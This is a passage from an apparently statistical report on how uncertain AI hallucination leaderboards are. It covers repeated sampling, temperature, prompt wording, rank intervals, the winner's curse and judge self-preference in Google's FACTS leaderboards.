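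Checking the answer key by hand is manageable for the models with the lowest hallucination rates. The grader marked only about 140 of Carbon's answers incorrect, so a few specialists could look up all of them and report how many were false, how many were right answers to questions with a wrong key, and how many were the grader's mistakes. The same check for Fable would involve about 660 answers and would matter less, because a few dozen wrong keys would hardly change a rate of 69%.

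## Repeating and rewording the question: chance, temperature and prompts

A leaderboard that collects one reply per item, as Artificial Analysis does, records only one of many replies the model could have given. Repeating the question, changing the temperature or rewording the prompt can turn a correct answer into a false one. Some of this variation averages out over a large test, but some shifts the model's overall score.

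### The same questions every day for ten weeks

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and published its first results in October 2026. Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* gives the number of chatbots as five. Staff annotated by hand the repeated replies to 22 questions, which ranged from simple factual queries to contested civic topics such as voter ID and asylum support. They scored the replies on five criteria, including consistency. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* defines a consistent chatbot as one that gives materially the same answer over time and however the user words the question.

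Many of the answers were reliable, and no model repeated the main falsehood behind any of the more sensitive civic questions. Answers were clearly inconsistent in only a handful of cases, including one in which a model failed to give a coherent answer. Chatbots repeatedly presented outdated information as current, and several described rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Consistency is not evidence of accuracy, since a chatbot could give the same outdated benefit rate every day for ten weeks.

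When a question is asked only once a day, differences between replies can reflect both chance and real changes, such as a product update or a new policy. Asking several times on the same day would help separate the two. Replies from one day differ mostly by chance, so if replies from different days differ more than replies from the same day, something else has changed.

Asking a chatbot the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks produces 1,540 replies. Suppose that 20% of them are false. If all the replies were independent, the standard error would be 1.0 percentage point. If the chatbot instead gave false answers to the same few questions every day, the standard error would be 8.5 points, the same as if each question had been asked only once. The true figure lies between the two, depending on how much the replies vary from day to day. This design can show how steady the answers to particular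 questions are, but 22 questions are too few to rank chatbots with similar rates of false replies.

### Right every time

Repetition also allows a stricter score. If a chatbot has a 98% chance of answering a question correctly each day, independently of the day before, it has only a 24% chance of getting through ten weeks without a mistake. On November 24, 2026, Google DeepMind released a test based on this idea. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes 544 elementary questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each with a seed question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic.

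The main score is the share of families in which a model answers all four questions correctly on four attempts each, 16 replies in all. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the testers sampled each question six times, with no web search or code. The usual formula for such scores averages over all 15 ways of choosing four replies from six. If Kelly and colleagues used it, a question with one wrong reply out of six earns a third of the credit, because five of the 15 choices avoid the wrong reply.

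The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8% of the questions correctly on a single try and got all 16 replies right in 92.4% of the families. If its errors had been spread evenly and independently over all the questions, it would have got all 16 right in only about 70% of the families (0.978¹⁶). Astra's errors must therefore be concentrated in a small number of families that it often gets wrong.

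That concentration is why the two scores can rank models differently. Here is an invented example with 100 families:

| Model | Right on one try | Right on all 16 replies |
|---|---|---|
| A: always right on 96 families, always wrong on the other four | 96% | 96% |
| B: a 98% chance of being right on every reply | 98% | 72% |

Someone who asks each question once will get fewer wrong answers from B. But someone who runs the same kinds of task thousands of times may prefer A, because it fails on predictable tasks that a person can take over, while B can fail on any task at any time.

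The published figures don't show such a reversal among the leaders. Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon ranked first, second and third on a single try, and *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports the same order on the stricter score. But the gaps between models are wider on the stricter score. The top five all scored between 96% and 98% on a single try, but ranged from 80.5% to 92.4% when every reply had to be right. Gemini 4 Carbon, in fifth place, went from about two points behind Astra to 12 points behind.

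All five models could solve every family when given several attempts, so they had the ability but did not use it consistently. Across all 18 models, the gap between solving a family given several attempts and solving it every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points.

Scoring by family also means a smaller sample. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, notes that the confidence intervals come from a bootstrap that resamples whole families to account for similarity between questions in the same family. With 136 families, a score of 92.4% has a standard error of up to 2.3 points. Astra's 12-point lead over Carbon is about 2.9 times its unpaired standard error. Carbon's lead of almost seven points over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 73.7%, is only 1.3 times its unpaired standard error. Outsiders can rerun only the 112 public questions,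 which make up 28 families. On those, Astra's score would have a standard error of up to 5 points.

The way Kelly and colleagues picked the questions probably widened the gap between the two scores. They tried candidate seed questions on five earlier models and kept only those that at least one model got wrong at least once in four attempts. Questions that models answer inconsistently are more likely to pass this filter than easy questions drawn at random. The questions are also slightly harder than the exam's name suggests. Four people tried each seed question and averaged 90.8% correct, well below the best models' single-try scores. Nobody has measured how often a person would get all 16 replies right.

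The exam is weaker evidence about hallucination than about consistency. Of the 544 questions, 316 include an image, and 73% of the wrong replies were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging directions. A model that makes these errors may still be consistent when it recalls a date. The same arithmetic applies, however, to any leaderboard that counts an item as failed if the model hallucinates even once. The failure rate rises with the number of attempts, so it means little unless the testers report that number. Model B would get every answer right in a family of four questions 92% of the time with one attempt per question and 72% of the time with four.

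### What repetition can narrow

Suppose that a model has some fixed chance *p*ᵢ of hallucinating on item *i*, close to zero for easy items and higher for hard ones. Its measured rate then varies for two reasons. The testers might have drawn items with other values of *p*ᵢ, and on the items they did draw, the model might have answered differently. Wang calls these two components data noise and prediction noise. With *n* items and *K* replies to each, the standard error of the rate is

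√((*V*(items) + *V*(answers)/*K*) / *n*)

where *V*(items) is the variance of *p*ᵢ across items, and *V*(answers) is the average of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ). When *K* is 1, the two parts add up to *p*(1 − *p*), as in the ordinary formula. Only the second part is divided by *K*.

For example, a model might never hallucinate on 90% of items and hallucinate half the time on the other 10%. Its hallucination rate would be 5%, with *V*(items) = 0.0225 and *V*(answers) = 0.025. The table shows the standard error if the testers repeat the same 1,000 items, and if they collect the same number of replies on new items instead.

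| Replies in total | Standard error, 1,000 items repeated | Standard error, a new item for every reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.69 points | 0.69 points |
| 2,000 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| 5,000 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 100,000 | 0.48 | 0.07 |

Repeating the test cannot bring the standard error below 0.47 points, because that part comes from the choice of items. Testers who ran the 1,000 items ten times and looked only at the spread between runs would calculate a standard error of 0.16 points for the average, but the true one is 0.50.

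The spread between runs is the right measure when only the particular questions matter. Wang gives the example of a driving theory test whose questions are public. Similarly, a charity that wants to know whether a chatbot explains the voter ID rules correctly has no interest in how it would answer other questions. A leaderboard uses its questions as a sample of everything users might ask, so it needs to account for variation between questions as well as between runs.

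Run totals are also a poor way to measure the spread. The true standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.8 times the value calculated from ten runs. Testers who keep the verdict on every reply can estimate the spread much more precisely, because each question then provides its own estimate of how much the answers vary. In Wang's simulation with 100 questions and five runs, the variance of the estimate based on totals was about 500 times that of the estimate based on individual questions.

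### Repetition helps more when comparing two models

A second model, B, has trouble with the same 10% of items but hallucinates on them 60% of the time, for an overall rate of 6%. With one reply per item on 1,000 shared items, a paired comparison has a standard error of 0.71 points, so the one-point gap is only 1.4 standard errors. With ten replies per item, the standard error falls to 0.24 points and the gap is more than four standard errors. Using 10,000 new items with one reply each would give a standard error of 0.22 points, which is only slightly lower.

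Repetition works so well here because pairing has already removed most of the variation between items. Almost all of the remaining error comes from randomness in the answers, which pairing cannot remove because each model's answers are sampled independently. If the two models tended to fail on entirely different items, ten replies per item would lower the standard error only from 1.05 points to 0.81.

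Real models are closer to the first case, at least on tests with right and wrong answers. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that chance in answering usually adds more uncertainty to the comparison than the choice of questions does. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from the questions was typically less than half of the standard error from answering. It was about a sixth for two versions of a model trained from the same starting point and tested on 500 programming tasks. At that ratio, averaging 36 replies per task would let testers detect a gap about a quarter as large as they could with one reply. Artificial Analysis's policy of a single run per model is therefore easier to defend for one model's score than for a narrow lead over the next model.

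Wang also found a rule of thumb for readers who have only the published totals. With one reply per question, the standard error of the gap between two models of similar strength is about the same as the standard error of either model's own score:

standard error of the gap ≈ √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The rule fits a simple model of question difficulty in which half the variance of each score comes from the questions and half from chance in answering. If the questions affect both models alike, their half cancels, and the variance of the gap between the models equals the variance of one score. For rates near 5% on 1,000 items, a gap of about 1.4 points would then reach 1.96 standard errors, compared with 1.9 points by the unpaired formula. Wang's data all come from tests of correctness, and he leaves open how well the findings apply to other kinds of test. Until someone checks the rule on hallucination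 judgments, 1.4 points is best treated as a rough minimum.

### What temperature changes

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random. Temperature *T* reshapes these probabilities before the draw by raising each one to the power 1/*T* and rescaling them to add up to 100%. Suppose that the model is about to write a person's birth year and considers three candidates:

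| Temperature | First candidate | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| 0.2 | 97% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Temperature 0 would require dividing by zero, so the software takes the most likely token instead. This removes the errors if the first candidate is the true year, but if the second is true, the model goes from being right 30% of the time to never being right. A low temperature therefore makes replies more uniform, but more accurate only on some items.

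Changing the temperature can reverse a ranking. In an invented example with 1,000 items, each item has one true and one false answer. Model A has a 40% chance of giving the false answer on each of 200 items, and model B has a 70% chance on each of 100. Both models always answer the rest correctly.

| Temperature | Model A's hallucination rate | Model B's hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0% | 7.0% |
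| 0.5 | 6.2% | 8.4% |
| 0 | 0% | 10.0% |

A has many items on which the true answer is only slightly more likely than a wrong one. B has fewer problem items, but on those a wrong answer is clearly more likely. This example is simplified, because choosing the likeliest token at every step of a long reply doesn't necessarily produce the likeliest answer, and a model may also decline to answer. But it shows why a rate measured at temperature 0, as in Vectara's original test, may not hold for a product that runs at a higher temperature. Testers can't always use the same temperature for every model either, because some reasoning models don't let users choose it.

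Many testers set the temperature to 0 to make their results reproducible, but this doesn't necessarily make them more precise. In Wang's results for CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code, the total variance in the gap between models was about the same at temperatures of 0.8 and 0.2. At 0.8, most of it came from chance in the models' answers, while at 0.2, most came from the choice of questions. At a low temperature, a question that a model would otherwise get right half the time becomes one that it nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. Which of the two happens depends on the question, so the uncertainty moves from the answers to the choice of questions.

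This also means that repetition stops helping. At temperature 0, the model with a 5% rate in the earlier example might hallucinate every time on 50 items and never on the other 950. Its standard error would then be 0.69 points whether the test was run once or a hundred times. Testers who plan to average several replies do better at the temperature that users get, which also measures the product as people use it.

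### Why temperature 0 still varies

A model at temperature 0 often gives different replies to the same prompt, though in principle it should give the same one every time. This happens because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of additions affects the result. With three significant digits, for example, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

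A provider's servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which the software adds numbers for each request. This has a tiny effect on a token's probability, but if two tokens are almost tied for most probable, it can change which one the model picks, and everything the model writes afterward may differ. The difference looks random to the user because nobody outside the company knows how busy the servers were.

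Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, demonstrated the effect in September 2025. Its engineers asked an open model from Alibaba's Qwen family 1,000 times, at temperature 0, to tell them about the physicist Richard Feynman, and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City." After the engineers rewrote the calculations so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 replies were identical.

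Both versions of the birthplace are true, so a judge would pass either one, and different replies don't necessarily mean different scores. A hallucination rate changes only when the near-tie is between a true continuation and a false one, or when the replies diverge later. Fixing the random seed is another common remedy, but Wang calls it brittle because it works only as long as the model stays exactly the same.

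### Prompt wording

Repeating one prompt many times does not show how a model would respond to another wording. Changes to a prompt can also have unexpected effects. Developers often include a few worked examples to show a model what a good answer looks like. The Open Data Institute (ODI) tried this with CitizenQuery-UK, its test of questions about British public services. With examples, the models wrote less, their accuracy fell, and their answers concentrated on information that the government's website did not support.

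In 2025, Giskard, a company that tests AI models, found with its Phare benchmark that telling models to keep answers short lowered their resistance to hallucination by up to 20%. Correcting a mistaken question takes more words than going along with it, so a model told to explain in one sentence why Einstein failed mathematics at school has little room to point out that he didn't fail. Models also debunked false claims up to 15% less often when users stated them confidently than when the wording was neutral. Anthropic's models and the largest Llama models were less affected by a confident tone than most others.

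These are the largest drops Giskard found, so they are weak evidence about a typical model. For a ranking, the size of the drop matters less than how much it varies between models. If a request for brevity raised every model's hallucination rate by five points, the order would stay the same, but it could change if one model's rate rose by seven points and another's by one.

Google DeepMind's exam captures part of this, since a model has to answer all four variants in a family. But the variants also change objects and layout, so a model may fail one because of a harder picture rather than the wording. NewsGuard asks about each claim in three ways that differ in the user's purpose as well as the words, so its average depends on how many prompts it gives to each kind of user.

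### One prompt for every model

Giving every model the same prompt is procedurally fair but can still favor one model. A developer may have trained its model on instructions that happen to resemble the leaderboard's. One model may respond to "answer concisely" with a single word, while another still adds a caveat. A sentence permitting the model to decline, such as the one in Vectara's new prompt, most helps models that would otherwise guess.

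In this invented example, the testers try four wordings on the same 1,000 items.

| Wording | Model A's hallucination rate | Model B's hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 5% | 6% |
| Request for a one-sentence answer | 12% | 7% |
| Question that presumes a falsehood | 9% | 8% |
| Neutral question, with permission to decline | 4% | 6% |
| Average | 7.5% | 6.75% |

A leaderboard that used only the neutral question would rank A first, and one that asked for short answers would rank B first by a wide margin, each correctly for its own prompt. Across the four wordings, B's average is lower by 0.75 points. But its lead has a standard deviation of 3.1 points between wordings, so the average lead has a standard error of about 1.5 points, twice the lead itself. The results therefore do not establish the order of the two models across wordings in general. Testing each wording on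 100,000 items would not change this, because the uncertainty comes from having tried only four wordings.

Letting each developer choose the prompt for its own model would remove one kind of unfairness but create another, because the scores would then measure how well the developers had tuned their prompts. Few users would see the same results.

Testers can use several wordings without collecting more replies. With 1,000 items, they can assign each of four wordings to a random 250 and give every model the same assignment, so they can still compare models item by item. The part of the error that comes from wording is then half as large as with a single prompt. The result for any one wording is less precise, with a standard error of about 1.4 points for a rate of 5% on 250 items. That matters to a company whose product always asks for short answers, since it needs the second row of the table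 more than the average.

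## How wide a model's rank can be: studies of ranking uncertainty

Leaderboards that report uncertainty usually give an interval for each score, but people often quote the rank. In 2026 the organizers of SHROOM-Visions, a contest in detecting hallucinations, published intervals for the ranks too. The 27 teams built programs that detect hallucinations in a model's answer to a question about an image. Given the image, question and answer, each program marks the hallucinated passages and sorts them into five types, such as invented objects and miscounts. To measure how stable the ranking was, Vázquez, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026*, resampled the test items 25,000 times and ranked the teams again each time. A team's 95% rank interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of its ranks.

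| Language | Entries ranked, with baseline | Interval of the first-placed team | Widest interval in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 28 | 1–10 | 1–15 |
| French | 21 | 1–7 | 1–14 |
| Italian | 21 | 1–9 | 1–14 |
| Chinese | 22 | 1–6 | 1–10 |

The contest ranks hallucination detectors, not the models that hallucinate, but its lesson also applies to model leaderboards. In both cases, the organizers average each entrant's scores over a common set of items and sort the averages, so error in the averages becomes error in the ranks, whatever the scores measure.

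However, the published intervals are probably much too wide for a test of this size. The contest's baseline marks nothing as hallucinated, so its score is the share of answers in which annotators found no hallucination. In English, that is 15.5% of 1,201 answers, and the 95% interval should run from about 13.5% to 17.5%. Vázquez and colleagues give 3% to 30%, which is what about 30 items would produce, and their interval for the Chinese baseline fits about 60 items. They suggest that English ranks are less stable because the scores are lower, but smaller resamples may be part of the reason.

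Drawing 30 items instead of 1,201 makes the noise about six times too large. In the English resamples, the runner-up overtook the leader 45% of the time, having scored 0.008 lower on a scale that ends at 1. That implies that the gap between them has a standard error of about 0.06, which would fall to about 0.01 on the full test. The leader was 0.045 ahead of the fourth team, so it would most likely stay in the top three with full-sized resamples. The published intervals better describe the uncertainty of a test with about 30 items, such as NewsGuard's audit, than that of the full test.

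### Two ways to build a rank interval

One way to estimate the uncertainty in a model's rank is the bootstrap, which the contest's organizers used. It resamples the data and ranks the models again after each draw.

The other way is to count. Compare a model with each of its rivals and see which differences are statistically significant. In a table of *M* models where first place is best,

best possible rank = 1 + number of models significantly better

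worst possible rank = *M* − number of models significantly worse

If 3 of a model's 20 rivals are significantly better and 8 are significantly worse, its rank lies between 4th and 13th, because each of the other 9 could be above or below the model.

The two methods can disagree when models are equally good. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, compared them on simulated leaderboards of 10 or 30 models with known true scores. If five models are truly tied for first, the true rank of each is the whole range from 1 to 5, and a correct interval must include all of it. The bootstrap's intervals contained the true rank 98% of the time without ties, but only 66% of the time with them. The counting method's intervals contained it 98% of the time even with ties.

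The bootstrap handles ties poorly because it resamples from the observed scores. When five equally good models are tested, one comes first by luck, and its lead carries over into the resamples. They place that model near the top too often and may almost never place it fifth. Counting only significant differences avoids this problem because a lead that isn't significant never narrows the interval.

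### Correcting for many comparisons

Counting requires many significance tests, and some will find differences that don't exist. At the usual 5% level, a test of two equal models will show one as better about one time in 20. For a model with 20 equal rivals, the chance of at least one false difference would be 64% if the 20 tests were independent. A table of 21 equal models has 210 pairs, so about ten pairs would appear to differ. Each false difference wrongly narrows a model's rank interval by one position.

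The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. It is safe but stricter than necessary. Sture Holm's procedure, which Neuhof and Benjamini use, gives the same protection and finds at least as many real differences. It uses p-values, the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the models were equal.

The procedure first finds the rivals that are better than a given model. With 20 rivals and an error allowance of 2.5%, it sorts their p-values from smallest to largest and checks whether the smallest is below 2.5% divided by 20, the next below 2.5% divided by 19, and so on. It stops at the first p-value that is too large, and every rival before that point counts as better. A second round, with its own 2.5% allowance, finds the rivals that are worse.

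### Rank intervals for a table like Vectara's

Vectara introduced its new dataset expecting it to provide "a more accurate ranking" of current models. With 7,731 articles, the hallucination rates are fairly precise, but many are close together. For example, in entries from the March 17, 2026 leaderboard quoted by the claim-checking site Lenz, Amazon's Nova Micro had a rate of 5.5% and DeepSeek-V3.1 was also between 5% and 6%.

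On a test of this size, another model's rate must be about 0.7 points above or below Nova Micro's for the difference to be significant in an unpaired comparison, before any correction. This example places Nova Micro's real rate in the middle of an invented table of 21 models, with rates from 3.5% to 7.5% in steps of 0.2 points.

| Hallucination rate | Position in the table | Rank interval without correction | With Holm's correction |
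|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 1 | 1–4 | 1–4 |
| 5.3% | 10 | 7–13 | 5–15 |
| 5.5% (Nova Micro) | 11 | 8–14 | 6–16 |
| 5.7% | 12 | 9–15 | 7–17 |

Nova Micro could hold any of seven positions without the correction, and any of eleven with it. Its two neighbors have almost the same intervals, so the table is little help in ordering the three models. The real leaderboard is longer, and its rates are not evenly spaced. Where many models' rates fall within one percentage point, the intervals cover more positions.

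Holm's correction doesn't widen the leader's interval. Sixteen of the 20 other models are so much worse than the leader that their comparisons easily meet the strictest thresholds. Four comparisons remain, so the threshold for the next one is 2.5% divided by four, which it just meets. The Bonferroni correction would have applied the strictest threshold to all 20 comparisons and widened the interval to 1–5.

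Vectara could narrow the intervals by comparing models article by article. If two models with hallucination rates near 5% shared about half their failures, a gap of roughly 0.5 points, instead of 0.7, would be enough to tell them apart. This comparison would still not account for errors by the automatic judge, which can put two models in the wrong order no matter how many articles they summarize.

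### Other questions or other subjects

A rank interval also depends on what the testers count as one unit of evidence. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, show this with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. They used results for 15 models, each with 570,000 answers from 57 subjects, 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the prompt. Grouping these answers differently changes the standard error of the average difference between two models, but not the average difference itself.

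| Unit | Number of units | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 570,000 | Models clearly separated |
| Prompt wording, averaged over all questions | 100 | Almost the same picture |
| Subject, averaged over questions and wordings | 57 | Many intervals overlap, and three models could each be fourth |

The subject-level intervals are wider because the models' relative strengths varied more from subject to subject than from wording to wording. The smaller number of subjects does not fully explain the difference, since the ranks stayed about as clear when Neuhof and Benjamini repeated the analysis with a random 57 of the 100 wordings. Wording can have only a small effect in multiple-choice questions, though, so this result may not hold for tests of hallucination in longer answers.

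Treating every answer as independent gives an interval for the questions and prompts in the test, but it does not show how the models would rank on subjects the test left out. Vectara's 7,731 articles cover only ten fields, so a company in an eleventh field has ten units of evidence about how the models would rank there. NewsGuard's test has a similar limit because it uses ten false claims.

Large tests can also make trivial differences statistically significant. In the analysis of single answers, some middle-ranked models had intervals containing just one rank although their accuracies were very close. The paper therefore suggests an indifference margin, a difference too small to matter in practice. With a margin of two points, one model counts as better only if the evidence shows it leads by more than two points. A buyer can then use the interval to estimate how many models are better by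 enough to matter.

*Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* goes a step further and predicts a model's rank on a subject that nobody has tested yet. The procedure starts with a rank interval for each tested subject, built by counting with Holm's correction. In the MMLU example, 47 subjects served for this and the other ten were held back as a check. For each model:

1. Sort the 47 best possible ranks and take the 12th from the top of the table.
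2. Sort the 47 worst possible ranks and take the 36th.
3. Use these two ranks as the ends of the predicted interval.

The guarantee requires only that new subjects resemble a random draw from the same source as the old ones. It is modest at these settings, where the intervals should contain the true rank at least 45% of the time, after allowing 50% for differences between subjects and 5% for errors within each subject. Raising that to 95% would require wider intervals. On the ten remaining subjects, the predicted intervals met the 45% target for every model.

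The evidence for a ranking can also be much stronger in one subject than in another. In high school macroeconomics the 15 models fell into clear groups, but in abstract algebra the intervals overlapped almost completely. An overall rank doesn't show this difference, and the same could be true of a hallucination rate averaged over law, medicine and sports.

### The winner's curse

Even if each model's score is right on average, the winner's score tends to be too good, because a model is more likely to come first when chance improves its score. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth.

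The lowest rate wins in a hallucination leaderboard, so the leader's measured rate tends to be lower than its true rate. Suppose ten models all have a true rate of 5% and each summarizes 1,000 articles. If their errors are independent, the lowest of the ten measured rates will average about 3.9%, roughly a fifth below the true rate. With 7,731 articles, it would average 4.6%. On a new set of articles, the winner's rate will probably rise toward 5%, which can look as if the model has got worse. The effect is smaller if the models tend to fail on the same articles, because the choice of articles then helps or hurts them all together.

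Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate the size of this effect by replaying the selection on resampled data. One of their examples is SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults with 500 tasks and 173 entries. Their correction has five steps:

1. Draw 268 of the 500 tasks at random, with replacement.
2. Rank all the entries on this draw and note the winner.
3. Subtract the winner's score on all 500 tasks from its score on the draw. The excess is the luck that helped it win.
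4. Average the excess over 5,000 draws and multiply by √(268/500), because luck plays a larger part in a smaller draw.
5. Subtract the result from the published top score. For a hallucination rate, the correction would raise the leader's rate instead.

The draws contain fewer tasks than the test because ties cause the same problem here as in bootstrap rank intervals. Full-sized draws would treat small leads that arose by luck as real. In smaller draws, random variation is much larger than those leads, so nearly equal models change places about as often as they should.

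Two entries shared first place on SWE-bench Verified with 79.2%, and the correction lowers their score to 78.3%. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than this 0.9-point reduction. Even at the 80% level, both leaders have rank intervals of 1 to 6.

Across 14 benchmarks, the correction to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded one point in seven. The largest correction was for an instruction-following test with only 50 tasks and 81 models, and the smallest was for one with 988 prompts. Xu and colleagues checked the method by ranking models on half of each test's tasks and scoring them again on the other half. The first half overstated the winner's score by 2.38 points on average. After correction, the average discrepancy was 0.73 points.

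The correction can be too large when the leader is far ahead. In a simulation with two models ten points apart, luck inflated the winner's score by less than 0.01 points, but the correction subtracted 0.18. This kind of luck explains little of a seven-point lead such as Gemini 4 Argon's in hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience.

Like a standard error, the winner's curse shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks. SWE-bench Verified would need about 2,500 tasks to bring the expected excess down to half a point, and about 63,000 for a tenth of a point. Keeping the questions private doesn't reduce the excess, because luck in the choice of questions affects a private test as much as a public one.

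SHROOM-Visions is the only one of the four studies about hallucination, and the other three used no hallucination data. Neuhof and Benjamini used simulations, MMLU and a benchmark for predictions from tabular data. Xu and colleagues used tests of programming, customer service, instruction following and answer quality. The statistical methods apply to any leaderboard that scores models on the same items, but the interval widths have to be calculated separately for each leaderboard.

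### Whether broad tiers are more stable than ranks

A leaderboard may still be useful if it can't show whether a model is fifth or eighth, as long as strong models stay near the top and weak ones near the bottom. Much of the evidence suggests that they do. In SHROOM-Visions, the English leader's rank interval was 1 to 10 and the baseline's was 18 to 27, so the two stayed well apart even though the resamples were probably far too small. On the tabular-data benchmark, one simple family of methods repeatedly ranked at the bottom across datasets.

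Leaderboards based on people's votes show the same contrast. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, changed individual votes in a set of 57,477 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. Reversing three chosen votes put a different model first, while changing up to 30 votes at random barely affected the overall order. Someone trying to manipulate the result would choose votes deliberately rather than at random. Hallucination tests don't use votes of this kind.

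The boundaries between tiers are much less stable than the broad order. Xu and colleagues form tiers by starting at the top of the table and adding models as long as all the rank intervals in the tier share at least one position. For SWE-bench Verified, the size of the top tier depends on the confidence level.

| Rank interval | Entries in the top tier, of 173 | Number of tiers |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13 | 15 |
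| 90% | 15 | 13 |
| 95% | 24 | 11 |
| 99% | 29 | 8 |

The tasks come from 12 software projects. When Xu and colleagues let all the tasks from one project vary together, the top tier shrank from 13 entries to four at the 80% level. They regard this as a stress test because 12 groups are so few. A company that buys only from the top tier could have a shortlist of four to 29 entries, depending on choices that most readers would not notice. A model just below the boundary may also be indistinguishable from one just above it.

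Tiers can also change with the kind of item. The SHROOM-Visions test set had three parts: randomly chosen model answers, model answers selected with another model's help, and human-written answers with deliberate errors. In every language, the teams' rankings were similar on the last two parts, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.97, where 1 means an identical order. Rankings on the random answers matched those on the human-written answers less closely, and in Chinese the correlation fell to 0.58 on the main measure.

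One English entry, L1cache, came 17th overall. It ranked third on the random answers but 21st on the human-written ones. L1cache uses only the text, not the image. Nearly all the human-written answers contained an error, whereas about 30% of the random ones had none, so a detector could gain more on the random answers by recognizing when to mark nothing. The top three teams overall stayed in the top four on all three parts.

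When Vectara changed its dataset, some models moved even further, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rose from 44th place to first. Rank intervals calculated from the old test would not have accounted for this, because every resample would have been drawn from the same short articles.

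## The same models on different leaderboards

Google's FACTS leaderboards score the same models on four tests of factual accuracy, which shows how a ranking changes with the task. Each score is the share of accurate responses, so higher is better, but a response can fail without containing a hallucination.

### Google's FACTS leaderboards

Google DeepMind (2024) launched the first test, FACTS Grounding, in December 2024. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes its 1,719 requests. Each comes with a document of up to 32,000 tokens, and the model has to write a long answer based only on that document. An answer counts as inaccurate if it contains even one unsupported claim, or if all three judges agree that it doesn't address the request. The second rule stops a model from scoring well with safe but vague replies.

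Disqualifying evasive answers changed which model ranked first. Before disqualification, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 85.8% and Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental scored 85.6%. Afterward, they scored 82.9% and 83.6%, respectively. The 95% intervals were nearly ±2 points, too wide to establish either order.

A year later, Google DeepMind (2025) announced a suite of four tests, which *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail.

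| Part | Items | Task | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | 1,719 | Answer from a supplied document | Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 |
| Parametric | 2,104 | Answer short questions from memory | Gemini 2.5 Pro, sampled three times |
| Search | 1,884 | Answer harder questions with a web search tool | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Multimodal | 1,522 | Answer questions about an image | An unnamed model with a human-written list of facts |

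The overall "FACTS Score" is the unweighted average of the four parts. The main table gives a 95% interval for each part but none for the average. If the errors in the four parts are independent, GPT-5's average has an interval of about ±1.2 points. Gemini 3 Pro's 6.7-point lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.3-point lead over GPT-5 could be.

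Some of the printed intervals don't match the number of items. The image test has 1,522 questions, so its intervals should be about ±2.5 points. For the leading models they are about ±3.5, which is what 750 questions would give. On Grounding, Claude 4.5 Opus has an interval of ±3.3 points, while most models have ±2.0 to ±2.4, so its score may come from only half of the prompts.

### Judge panels and self-preference

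The first FACTS leaderboard used a panel of three judges, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because models tend to favor their own writing. Jacovi and colleagues found that judges rated their own responses 3.23% higher on average, though they don't show the calculation. In a rough check using their published scores, the three judges gave their own responses an average of 82.9% and one another's 80.9%, a preference of two points.

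The judges differed much more in strictness. On the public prompts, GPT-4o passed 71.7% of its own responses, while Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 86.7% of them. But a strict judge lowers every model's score, while self-preference raises the scores of only some models.

On the original panel, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each had one judge, and all the tested models came from these companies, so the preference largely canceled out. The current Grounding panel has judges only from Google and OpenAI. If a preference of 3.23 points extends to all of a company's models, it adds about 1.6 points to the averages of Google and OpenAI models and nothing to those of Anthropic or xAI models. That could change the order of models with close scores, but it is too small to account for the 15-point gap between GPT-5 and Grok 4.

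A panel also can't remove errors that its members share. Cheng and colleagues tested the new judges on 320 responses that people had labeled. Their figures imply that 68 of these contained unsupported claims. GPT-5 caught 46 of the 68 and wrongly flagged 69 of the 252 sound responses. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 33 and wrongly flagged 42. If the two judges' average error rates held for every model, a true gap of ten points between two models would appear as 3.6 points, and a flawless model would score 78%.

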